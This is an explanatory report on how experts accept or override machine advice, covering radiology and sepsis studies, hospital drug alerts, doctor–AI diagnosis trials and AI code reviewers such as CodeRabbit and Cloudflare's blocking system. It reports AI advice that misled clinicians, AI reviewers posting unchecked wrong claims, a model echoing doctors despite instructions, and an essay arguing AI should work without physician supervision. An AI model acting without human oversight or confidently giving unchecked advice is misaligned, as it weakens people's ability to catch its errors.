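Senior experts might resist bad advice better, or they might resist all advice. There is evidence for both.

Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed a person's weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals heavily discounted both kinds of advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's, because they ignored useful information. When the advice came from people, the two groups were about equally accurate.

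That result depends on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12 percent chance that sanctions would be imposed over a cyber attack, and they were. Still, older research points the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists at three levels of experience read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the three groups rated 80 to 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 percent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced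 ones 45.5 percent. The inexperienced group was also more likely to follow the AI when it wrongly suggested a more suspicious rating.

When the AI was right, the very experienced radiologists were no less accurate than their juniors. This suggests that they didn't simply ignore it more, as the national security professionals did at the expense of their accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that the radiologists could check each suggestion against the image, while nobody in 2016 could check a forecast about 2017. Seniority may help most where experts can inspect the evidence for a finding themselves. Even so, wrong advice cut the most experienced radiologists' accuracy almost in half.

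In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 less specialized physicians from emergency and internal medicine. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but some participants believed they came from an AI system. Two of the suggestions were wrong, and 28 percent of the radiologists were misled by both, compared with 42 percent of the other physicians.

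The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced their diagnoses no less. Surveys are therefore an unreliable way to find out whether senior staff resist a tool, since a doctor can criticize an AI system and still follow it. Radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall, but none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including experience, predicted who would follow bad advice.

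Schlicker and colleagues also found that experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial. The trial was a weak test of this, because only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians and 18 were final-year medical students.

These studies also measure different things. National security professionals differ from the public in much more than rank, and radiologists differ from emergency physicians in training. Only the mammogram study was designed to compare junior and senior members of one specialty, and it had 27 participants. An organization therefore has little basis to predict how a particular senior expert will respond to a contrary finding.

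### Remedies for the individual

The best-tested remedy for aversion is to give people some control over the machine's answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Everyone learned that an available statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When using the model meant accepting its predictions unchanged, 32 percent of participants chose to use it. The share was 76 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could overrule half of the predictions.

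In a second experiment with 816 people, even slight control over the model made people more likely to use it. The share who used it rose from 47 percent when they could not adjust its predictions to 68 percent when they could adjust them by 2 percentiles. Allowing 5 or 10 percentiles raised the share only to 71 percent. In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate predictions than those who could not, mainly because more of them used it.

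A finding that a tumour is present or absent is harder to adjust than a numerical forecast. An organization could let an expert revise the finding's severity, or choose among several responses to it, while keeping the finding itself on record. This suggestion extrapolates from numerical forecasts, where letting participants make adjustments improved accuracy because the model was better than they were. If being allowed to make small adjustments makes an expert more comfortable with a bad model, it will do harm.

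Showing people how accurate a machine is can still leave them trusting it too little or too much. The participants who saw a model outperform them in 2015 turned away from it. Kotzian and colleagues found that people were less likely to notice superior performance in an algorithm than in a person, so an algorithm had to outperform by a larger margin to seem better. In the heart-sound trial, the figure of 96 percent may have kept people relying on a system that no longer deserved their trust.

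The doctors in that trial needed to know how the AI had done on the last 20 recordings, but they received no feedback during the test. In a hospital, it may take months to learn the correct answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to watch for shifts in a system's performance, and that the system should also show how uncertain each answer is.

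A third idea is to have experts commit to their own view before they see the machine's. In theory, they then examine the case properly and treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence, instead of looking for signs that confirm it. This did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last set of recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first ended up with 52 percent of their answers correct, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

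This result is the opposite of what experiments on attachment suggest, since people who have formed a view usually cling to it. Perhaps these participants had little confidence to begin with. On average they rated their own skill at interpreting heart sounds in the middle of a five-point scale, and they were facing a system with an impressive reputation. With only 24 people in each group, the result does not prove that judging first makes people worse, but it does mean that an organization cannot rely on judging first to catch a failing machine.

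Recording an independent first view can still be worthwhile because it shows how accurate experts are without the machine and how often they abandon a correct answer because of it. The researchers could tell that bad advice had pulled people below their unaided accuracy only because half the participants had written down their first answers. Practice at unaided judgment may also help doctors keep their skills.

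Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use an algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The researchers recommend further tests of two such changes: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

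Both changes would make people more willing to use an algorithm without giving them any evidence about the specific finding. That is useful where experts keep rejecting correct findings, but it would make matters worse where they already accept wrong ones. For example, hearing that their colleagues liked the system would not have helped the physicians who went along with meaningless labels.

Training on specific cases could address both errors. Gaube and colleagues propose that doctors begin with a set of test cases chosen to show where an AI system does well and where it fails. The set could include correct findings that experts tend to reject and wrong ones they tend to accept. The researchers have not tested the idea, and they consider the best form of training an open question. An organization that tried it would at least learn which of the two errors its experts make more often.

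## What hospitals show about overriding machine findings

Hospitals have studied real overrides for more than two decades, mostly of technology simpler than the AI in recent experiments. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software checks the order, usually against fixed rules, and warns of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. Doctors can dismiss most of these warnings with a click. Hospitals have since added models that predict sepsis and other emergencies, and researchers are now testing AI systems that propose a full diagnosis.

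### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override 79.8 percent of drug interaction warnings overall, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent, according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of many kinds of drug alert and found override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 percent.

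These figures depend partly on what researchers count as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* included orders that doctors dropped after an alert and then placed again within 48 hours. Many doctors did this, and a simple count would have recorded them as accepting the alert.

An override can also be a decision to look further. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 out of 1,243 times. In 650 of those overrides, they selected a reason saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They may not have followed through, but few were rejecting the alert as wrong.

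Deterioration alerts, which warn that a patient is getting worse, are even harder to sort into accepted and overridden. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* reports how nurses on an obstetric unit answered 2,643 alerts in 2019 and 2020. For 52 percent, they recorded that a doctor already knew and treatment was under way. For 28 percent they said they would notify a doctor, and for 16 percent that they had provided treatment. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts went unanswered. The alerts in the first group were redundant but nobody disputed them, so a hospital could reasonably count them as either accepted or overridden.

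### Judging each override

Some researchers have also asked whether each override was justified. To decide, pharmacists or doctors usually read the patient's chart and compare the stated reason for the override with published guidelines. The reason might be that the patient had taken the same drug before without trouble.

One study in Poly and colleagues' review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered several kinds of outpatient alert. Clinicians overrode 77 percent of drug-allergy alerts and 78 percent of alerts about kidney function. The study's reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 percent of the kidney overrides. Clinicians therefore inappropriately overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. The hospital could probably have dropped many of the allergy alerts, but dropping the kidney alerts because clinicians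 overrode them about as often would have removed warnings that were usually sound.

Reviewers' verdicts on overrides varied widely between studies, even though two people judging the same overrides within one study nearly always agreed. For interaction alerts in intensive care, reviewers in one study judged none of the overrides appropriate, while those in another judged 82 percent appropriate. Clinicians in one unit may have made much worse decisions, but the alerts or the reviewers' criteria may also have differed. Agreement between two pharmacists who apply the same criteria doesn't show that the criteria are right.

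Evidence of harm to patients would be more convincing, and five of the 23 studies looked for it. According to the review, all five found more adverse drug events from inappropriate overrides. So some of the overrides that reviewers criticize do harm patients, although the review doesn't give the number that would have to be prevented to avoid one injury.

### Bad alerts and stubborn clinicians

A manager can't conclude from an 80 percent override rate alone that the alerts are useless or that the doctors are stubborn.

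*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 doctors and other prescribers with the highest override rates in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers drew eight overrides at random from each prescriber. Of these 496 overrides, 68.2 percent were appropriate, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, more than a quarter put the patient at risk of very low blood pressure or a sharp fall in it, and about a fifth risked serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to certain drug combinations. Punishing frequent overriders would therefore have penalized mostly good decisions, but their overrides still needed review to catch the inappropriate ones.

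Differences between departments can be just as misleading. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines an alert that warned doctors about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Emergency doctors overrode it 4 percent of the time and rheumatologists 57 percent. But doctors overrode 60 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4 percent of the rest. Rheumatologists treat long-term joint pain, so their patients are more likely to have taken one. The gap between departments may therefore come largely from the patients, although earlier use does not prove that the drug was safe for them.

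The rate at which doctors accept alerts also reflects how hard the software makes it to proceed. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialty hospital that set its prescription alerts at three levels of authority. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 percent, and reminders stopped 1 percent. The three levels covered different problems, so authority does not explain the whole difference. Still, a high acceptance rate for mandatory alerts is weak evidence that doctors found them persuasive.

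Some alerts go to people who have no reason to act on them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the patient's record. Dismissing it was the only sensible response, and retraining the outpatient doctors would not have fixed the problem.

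Hospitals often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant alerts lead people to dismiss relevant ones too. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, reviewed 22 earlier reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They argue that fatigue should produce similar override rates for all kinds of alert, because a tired doctor dismisses everything. If doctors mainly misjudge interaction alerts, the cause may be that those alerts are unclear about the danger. Cutting alerts would then do little good and might remove some that matter. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. To do this, a hospital would have to judge individual overrides, which takes far more work than counting them.

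A system that clinicians mostly override can still be worth having. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient safety research, finds moderately strong evidence that computerized ordering with drug alerts reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries. If one alert in five changes an order and some of those changes prevent serious mistakes, it may be worth putting up with the other four.

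### Sepsis prediction

Sepsis alerts present all these difficulties, and the accuracy of one widely used model was also in dispute. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, built a sepsis model that hospitals adopted widely. Researchers later tested it on their own patients and reported its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first model produced scores from 0.47 to 0.83. The model was therefore useless in one test and fairly good in another, so a nurse's reason to trust an alert depended on which result applied to that hospital.

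Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its model, and that it had since released a second version that performs better. Outcomes can improve even when a model has a poor AUC, because an inaccurate alert can still prompt staff to check on patients more often, and hospitals that install an alert may improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time.

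The second version came out in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used a fixed formula, while the second trains on local patients and combines many decision trees. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. This is a clear improvement on much of the first version's record and supports part of Epic's reply. But the study also found that performance varied widely between institutions and that staff received a great many alerts, only a small share of which were correct.

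A model can have a good AUC and still produce mostly false alarms, because few patients have sepsis. In the earlier made-up example, only 40 of the model's 135 alerts were real. A clinician who dismissed all 135 would be right 70 percent of the time but would miss 40 patients with a life-threatening illness. A low override rate would also be suspicious here, because it would mean staff were treating many patients unnecessarily. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model locally, plan for false positives and silence some alerts.

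Clinicians may have good reason to dismiss even a correct alert. Those interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, but also when someone was already evaluating the patient for sepsis, when the alert interrupted urgent care, or when they were not on the patient's main team. Only the first reason involves disagreeing with the alert, so a dismissal doesn't prove that the alert was false.

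Timing matters for the same reason. A test that takes each patient's highest score during a stay can credit the model with a success even if the score peaked after doctors had started antibiotics. The useful figure for settling a dispute is how often the model is right while the doctor still thinks the patient does not have sepsis. An AUC for all patients does not measure this.

False alarms also affect other patients' care. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. For a rare condition, it would be excellent if half the alerts were real. But hospital policy required staff to assess every alert, and Mitchell said this pulled nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser said that its care teams still make the decisions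 and that it tests and monitors the tools rigorously.

### How UC Davis tested a monitor

UC Davis introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor, on a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and called it "transformational". Beebe found its alerts vague because they reported a change in vital signs without specifics, and she often followed them to no purpose. As a union representative, she had asked for a formal discussion before the rollout. She says managers had few clear answers about how fast nurses should respond or how the device would work on different body types.

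Beebe says the pilot lasted about a year and showed that nurses identified the sickest patients much sooner than the device did. UC Davis, which ran the device alongside its existing monitors, said only that the alerts offered no clear advantage.

The article gives no figures from the pilot, so outsiders cannot check either explanation. But the hospital was right to ask whether the alerts gave staff new information, because even accurate alerts may not. UC Davis's experience was not unusual. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that examined alerts from such devices. Of these, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones.

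### Doctors and AI on the same diagnosis

Unlike an alert, which flags one specific problem, a language model can propose several diagnoses and give reasons for each. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested what happens when doctors work with such a model. They recruited 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, and gave each up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and point out any disagreements.

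In one group, 43 doctors answered first, using ordinary references such as medical databases. They then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In the other group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing who had written it. The scale covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

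| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI clearly beat ordinary references. The differences among the last three rows could all be due to chance, because the trial had only 30 answers from the AI alone and was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points between the two groups of doctors. But on final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. This is probably because doctors find an answer more persuasive when they see it first, which helps when the answer is usually right.

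The doctors who answered first were also scored before and after seeing the AI's analysis. Their scores for final diagnoses and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent, and most of the drops were a single point. In this setting, challenging doctors with the AI's analysis did more good than harm, though in some cases a doctor abandoned a better answer.

The AI could be swayed too. In a sample of 58 cases, the researchers checked how often all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list. This happened in 3 percent of cases when the AI answered first and in 48 percent when it had already seen the doctor's diagnoses, even though it was told to disregard them. A doctor who sought a second opinion this way got one that partly repeated their own. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI disagrees with a senior doctor should therefore not show it the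 doctor's opinion beforehand.

In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors using a language model without these special instructions did no better than doctors with ordinary references, while the model alone scored far higher than both groups. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the new way doctors and the model worked together. That is plausible, but the doctors in the later trial were also more likely to have used generative AI before. About a third of those in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8 percent in the later one.

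The AI's usefulness also depends on its advice being mostly right. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the AI's advice. One written case described a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. Those who had access to flawed advice on three of their six cases scored an average of 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those whose advice was accurate throughout.

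Bihorac also reports a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used did little to prevent this. In both studies, the clinicians were free to reject the advice but often did not.

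### The case against physician supervision

If doctors tend to accept bad advice and sometimes reject good advice, their supervision may not be worth much. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, takes this argument further. Ezekiel Emanuel (a bioethicist and former White House health adviser), Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, having a doctor correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

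They apply this to five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do such work unsupervised in some settings by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) takes its main evidence about supervision from a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. It reports that adding AI improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person to a better AI lowered performance compared with the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors working with AI did not outperform AI alone. The essay attributes this partly to algorithm aversion and partly to deskilling, the loss of ability that comes from leaving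 a task to a machine.

The claim that AI already diagnoses better than doctors rests on separate comparisons. In one, OpenAI's o3 model listed the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many difficult cases as doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. That restriction exaggerates the AI's advantage over doctors in normal practice.

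Two of the essay's four authors have a direct financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla is an investor in Curai and OpenAI. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Neal Khosla saying that Curai's mission was to prove that AI could outperform people at the core thinking work of medicine. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the essay relies on and how it describes them, but they don't make the experiments wrong.

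Some replies defend the doctor's role without disputing the accuracy figures. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026)). Patients' wishes are relevant to who should treat them, but do not show that supervision catches errors. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that only a human clinician can weigh a patient's circumstances, accept a risk and answer for the outcome. Their argument supports giving doctors the right to decide treatment, and better diagnostic software would not refute it.

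Prasad, a physician who finds the essay's view plausible, questions how much of the human role needs a specialist. A nurse with a good bedside manner could comfort a patient who needs it while AI handles the medical reasoning.

The strongest empirical objection is that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the claim "remains unproven" for this reason. The essay itself includes this caveat, and Emanuel says a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment has held back real-world tests. A written case also leaves out much of a doctor's job, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to include.

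Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticizes, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given a well-prepared set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond to an Oxford study that Wachter had cited, in which AI diagnosed poorly when laypeople described the cases. They point out that these people were relaying someone else's symptoms and could turn "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache, which a real patient would be less likely to do.

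They also cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. The AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and a doctor then saw the patient with access to those recommendations. By their account, the doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. These visits are closer to the disputes hospitals face than any written case. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a critique of the research, sets out the study's serious limits. The visits were to a virtual urgent care service and mostly concerned simple respiratory or urinary complaints. The AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21 percent of cases, and the experts who decided which recommendation was better were not blinded. The doctors also may not have read the AI's advice, so some of the differences may not have been deliberate overrides.

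Ranji adds in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that, over decades of trying to raise the quality of care, hospitals have often improved things that are easy to measure, such as whether staff follow a guideline, without making patients any better off. Ranji cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. A more accurate diagnosis may also fail to help the patient if the treatment would have been the same.

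The Kenyan trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it cannot show how AI would do alone. By Ranji's standard, anyone who says that a doctor's supervision makes AI safer also needs evidence from patients' outcomes, and none of these replies includes any.

### When a veto helps

Emanuel explained the central argument to Southwick with a hypothetical AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. He said a doctor who corrects such a system is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. Whether that is true depends on two rates that can't be determined from average accuracy.

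Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Let *r* be the share of its wrong answers that the doctor replaces with right ones, and let *s* be the share of its right answers that the doctor replaces with wrong ones. With the doctor in charge, accuracy is:

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *as*. Suppose the doctor corrects half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the doctor's veto improves accuracy as long as they spoil fewer than about 5.6 percent of its right answers. If the AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, the limit is about one right answer in 2,000. Few people are that careful, so Emanuel's reasoning holds for an AI that good. But the 99.9 percent figure is hypothetical, and the AI in Everett's trial scored 87 percent on tidy written cases.

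Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the 99.9 percent system handles 10,000 cases and makes ten errors, and the doctor corrects five of them but changes 1 percent of the right answers, or about 100, to wrong ones. The veto lowers accuracy, but it is still worthwhile if each error it prevents is, on average, more than 20 times as harmful as each one it introduces, as when a doctor stops a fatal dose but orders some unnecessary blood tests.

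The hospital evidence fits this account. Letting clinicians overrule the software has worked well for drug-allergy alerts, which often warn about a risk that the clinician has good reason to discount. It appears to have done harm in simple urgent care visits, where the AI had itself questioned the patient and gave advice only when its confidence was high. Doctors often failed to veto planted errors.

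None of these studies reports *r* and *s* for a hospital's real disputes. To estimate them, a hospital would need to record the AI's advice, the doctor's prior opinion, the doctor's final action, and the patient's later outcome. The outcome is usually missing even for drug alerts, which hospitals have logged for decades. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and found that only five assessed clinical outcomes.

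## What software teams show about blocking, overriding and verifying

Software teams can often find out sooner than hospitals who was right, because they can run the disputed code and see what happens. In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change and comments on it before the team adds it to the project. The author revises the change or explains why not, until an authorized reviewer approves it. AI systems now write many of these comments, and public projects keep the whole exchange, so researchers can count developers' responses.

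### How developers respond to AI comments

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,073 comments that CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, made in 239 public GitHub projects. All of the comments had drawn a reply. Developers accepted 36.4 percent of them, by changing the code or opening a ticket to do so later. They rejected 56.3 percent and referred the other 7.3 percent to a colleague.

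In 43.3 percent of the rejections, the developer answered that the problem did not exist. For example, CodeRabbit warned that a program would keep loading new pages forever, and the developer explained that the server determines whether there is another page. In 42 percent, the developer had chosen the weaker code on purpose, perhaps for a prototype, or preferred another style. The remaining rejected comments repeated something the team already knew or went beyond the purpose of the change. Developers therefore denied the problem existed in about 24 percent of all the comments they answered, and disputed only the suggested change in about as many. The rejection rate of 56 percent overstates how often they thought CodeRabbit was wrong.

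The figures also leave out most of CodeRabbit's comments. It made 332,693 in these projects, and more than 90 percent got no reply. The results therefore miss developers who fixed a problem or ignored a comment without replying. A language model classified nearly all the replies, following instructions to count a reply as a rejection if it was neither an acceptance nor a question to a colleague. That rule may have inflated the number of rejections slightly.

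*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared how often developers adopted replacement code suggested by AI and human reviewers across 300 public projects. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the AI reviewers' 88,011 suggestions and 56.5 percent of the human reviewers' 25,673. A suggestion counted as adopted if a later edit changed the same line, brought it closer to the suggested code than to the original, and survived into the finished project.

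Developers adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI reviewers and about 14,500 from people. But they also had about 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people. Whether the AI reviews are worthwhile depends on how long it takes to dismiss a bad suggestion and how much damage the adopted ones prevented, and the study measured neither.

Both studies describe tools that are now at least a year old. The CodeRabbit data end in September 2025, and the tool's acceptance rate had been rising by about half a percentage point a month. Models have since become much better at the related task of finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

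### Why adoption is not correctness

Zhong's team also examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. The largest group, 28.7 percent, were incorrect, meaning that the new code would have broken the program or contradicted how the project worked. In one case, an AI reviewer reported that the program would fail to compile because a name lacked a prefix. Another part of the project supplied the prefix, and a contributor replied, "No, there is no problem in the build." The reviewer could have checked this by compiling the program before commenting.

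In another 24 percent, the AI reviewer found a real problem but the developer fixed it differently. These count as failures in an adoption rate, even though the finding led to a repair.

Developers can also adopt suggestions that make the code worse. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions added about twice as many statements as adopted human ones, along with more branches for the program to follow. Some of that extra code may handle errors that people overlooked and some may only make the program harder to maintain, but the measurements cannot separate the two. An author may also accept a doubtful suggestion from a colleague because the change needs that colleague's approval, which would widen the gap between human and AI adoption rates for a reason unrelated to quality.

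Neither study checked whether the bugs reported in rejected comments later appeared in use. The studies therefore show how developers treat AI reviewers, and only indirectly how often the reviewers are right.

This matters if a team wants to train its tools on past decisions. Lin and colleagues built small models that predict which comments developers will reject, so that a team could hide those comments in advance. The best model flagged 87 percent of the comments developers had rejected, and 68 percent of the comments it flagged were ones they had rejected. If developers would reject 56 of every 100 comments, the filter would hide about 49 of those 56, which would save a lot of reading. But it would also hide about 23 of the 44 comments that developers would have accepted or discussed, roughly half of the useful ones. And because it learns from developers' past decisions, it would also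 learn to hide the kinds of valid comments they tend to reject by mistake.

### Cloudflare's reviewer

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for many websites, describes an AI reviewer that can block a code change in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The system first sorts each merge request (another name for a pull request) by size and risk. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer. A large change, or any change to security-sensitive files, gets the full set of up to seven specialists, which cover areas such as security, performance and documentation.

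Each specialist has instructions on what to flag and what to leave alone. The security reviewer, for instance, is told to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found that without such limits the reviewers produced a stream of speculative warnings that developers would soon learn to ignore. The specialists label every finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A critical finding is a flaw that would cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit.

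A coordinator, which runs on a more capable model, then merges duplicate findings and drops those that seem false or trivial. When it is unsure, it reads the source code. It decides by a fixed scale:

| What remains after filtering | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only suggestions | Approves |
| Some warnings, but no risk to live systems | Approves with comments |
| Several warnings that point to a pattern of risk | Withdraws its approval |
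| Any critical finding, or a danger to live systems | Blocks the merge |

Most findings are therefore only advice. The engineer can change the code, and the system will review it again with its earlier findings at hand. The engineer can also reply to a finding. If the reply is "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved. If it is "I disagree", the coordinator reads the engineer's reasons and either closes the discussion or posts a counterargument.

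As a result, an engineer who accepts that a flaw is real but declines to fix it seems to face less resistance than one who says the flaw does not exist. Engineers in a hurry therefore have a reason to write "won't fix" in both cases. When they do, readers can't tell from the record whether they disputed that the flaw existed or only declined to fix it.

At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can comment "break glass" to force an approval, whatever the AI found. The company intended this for urgent repairs. The system checks for the comment before starting a review, so the override works even when the AI provider is down. It also logs each override.

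### What a 0.6 percent override rate proves

Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, Cloudflare engineers used the "break glass" override 288 times across 48,095 merge requests, or 0.6 percent. Cloudflare says it is proudest of this figure.

Most of those 48,095 requests cannot have needed an override, because the system blocks only the most serious cases. Cloudflare's breakdown by reviewer lists 7,425 critical findings. If each were in a different merge request, about 15 percent of requests would have had one, and 288 overrides would be 3.9 percent of those. The number of blocked requests was probably lower than 7,425, since requests averaged 2.7 reviews each and the system repeats a finding until someone deals with it. If each blocked request had three critical findings, the override rate would be about 12 percent.

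Even that is only an illustration, because the breakdown omits about 14,000 of the month's 159,103 findings, and the system can block a change as dangerous to live systems even when there is no critical finding. Some engineers may also have used the break-glass override because of an outage or a deadline, without disputing anything. The published numbers do not show how often engineers overrode an actual block, but the rate could easily be many times 0.6 percent.

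The count of overrides is also incomplete. The 0.6 percent figure includes only "break glass" overrides, so it leaves out any findings, even critical ones, that engineers set aside by closing them with "won't fix." Cloudflare does not say how often this happens.

A low override rate also doesn't show that the blocks were correct, because an engineer may find it quicker to make a pointless change than to ask for an override that goes on record. The same doubt applies to mandatory prescription alerts in hospitals.

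The figure does show that the system rarely obstructed people so badly that they overrode it. I think this matters, because engineers who had to bypass a blocking tool every day would soon demand its removal. To learn whether the tool is right, Cloudflare would have to report how each blocked request ended (with a fix, a reply or a forced approval) and have someone check a sample of each outcome.

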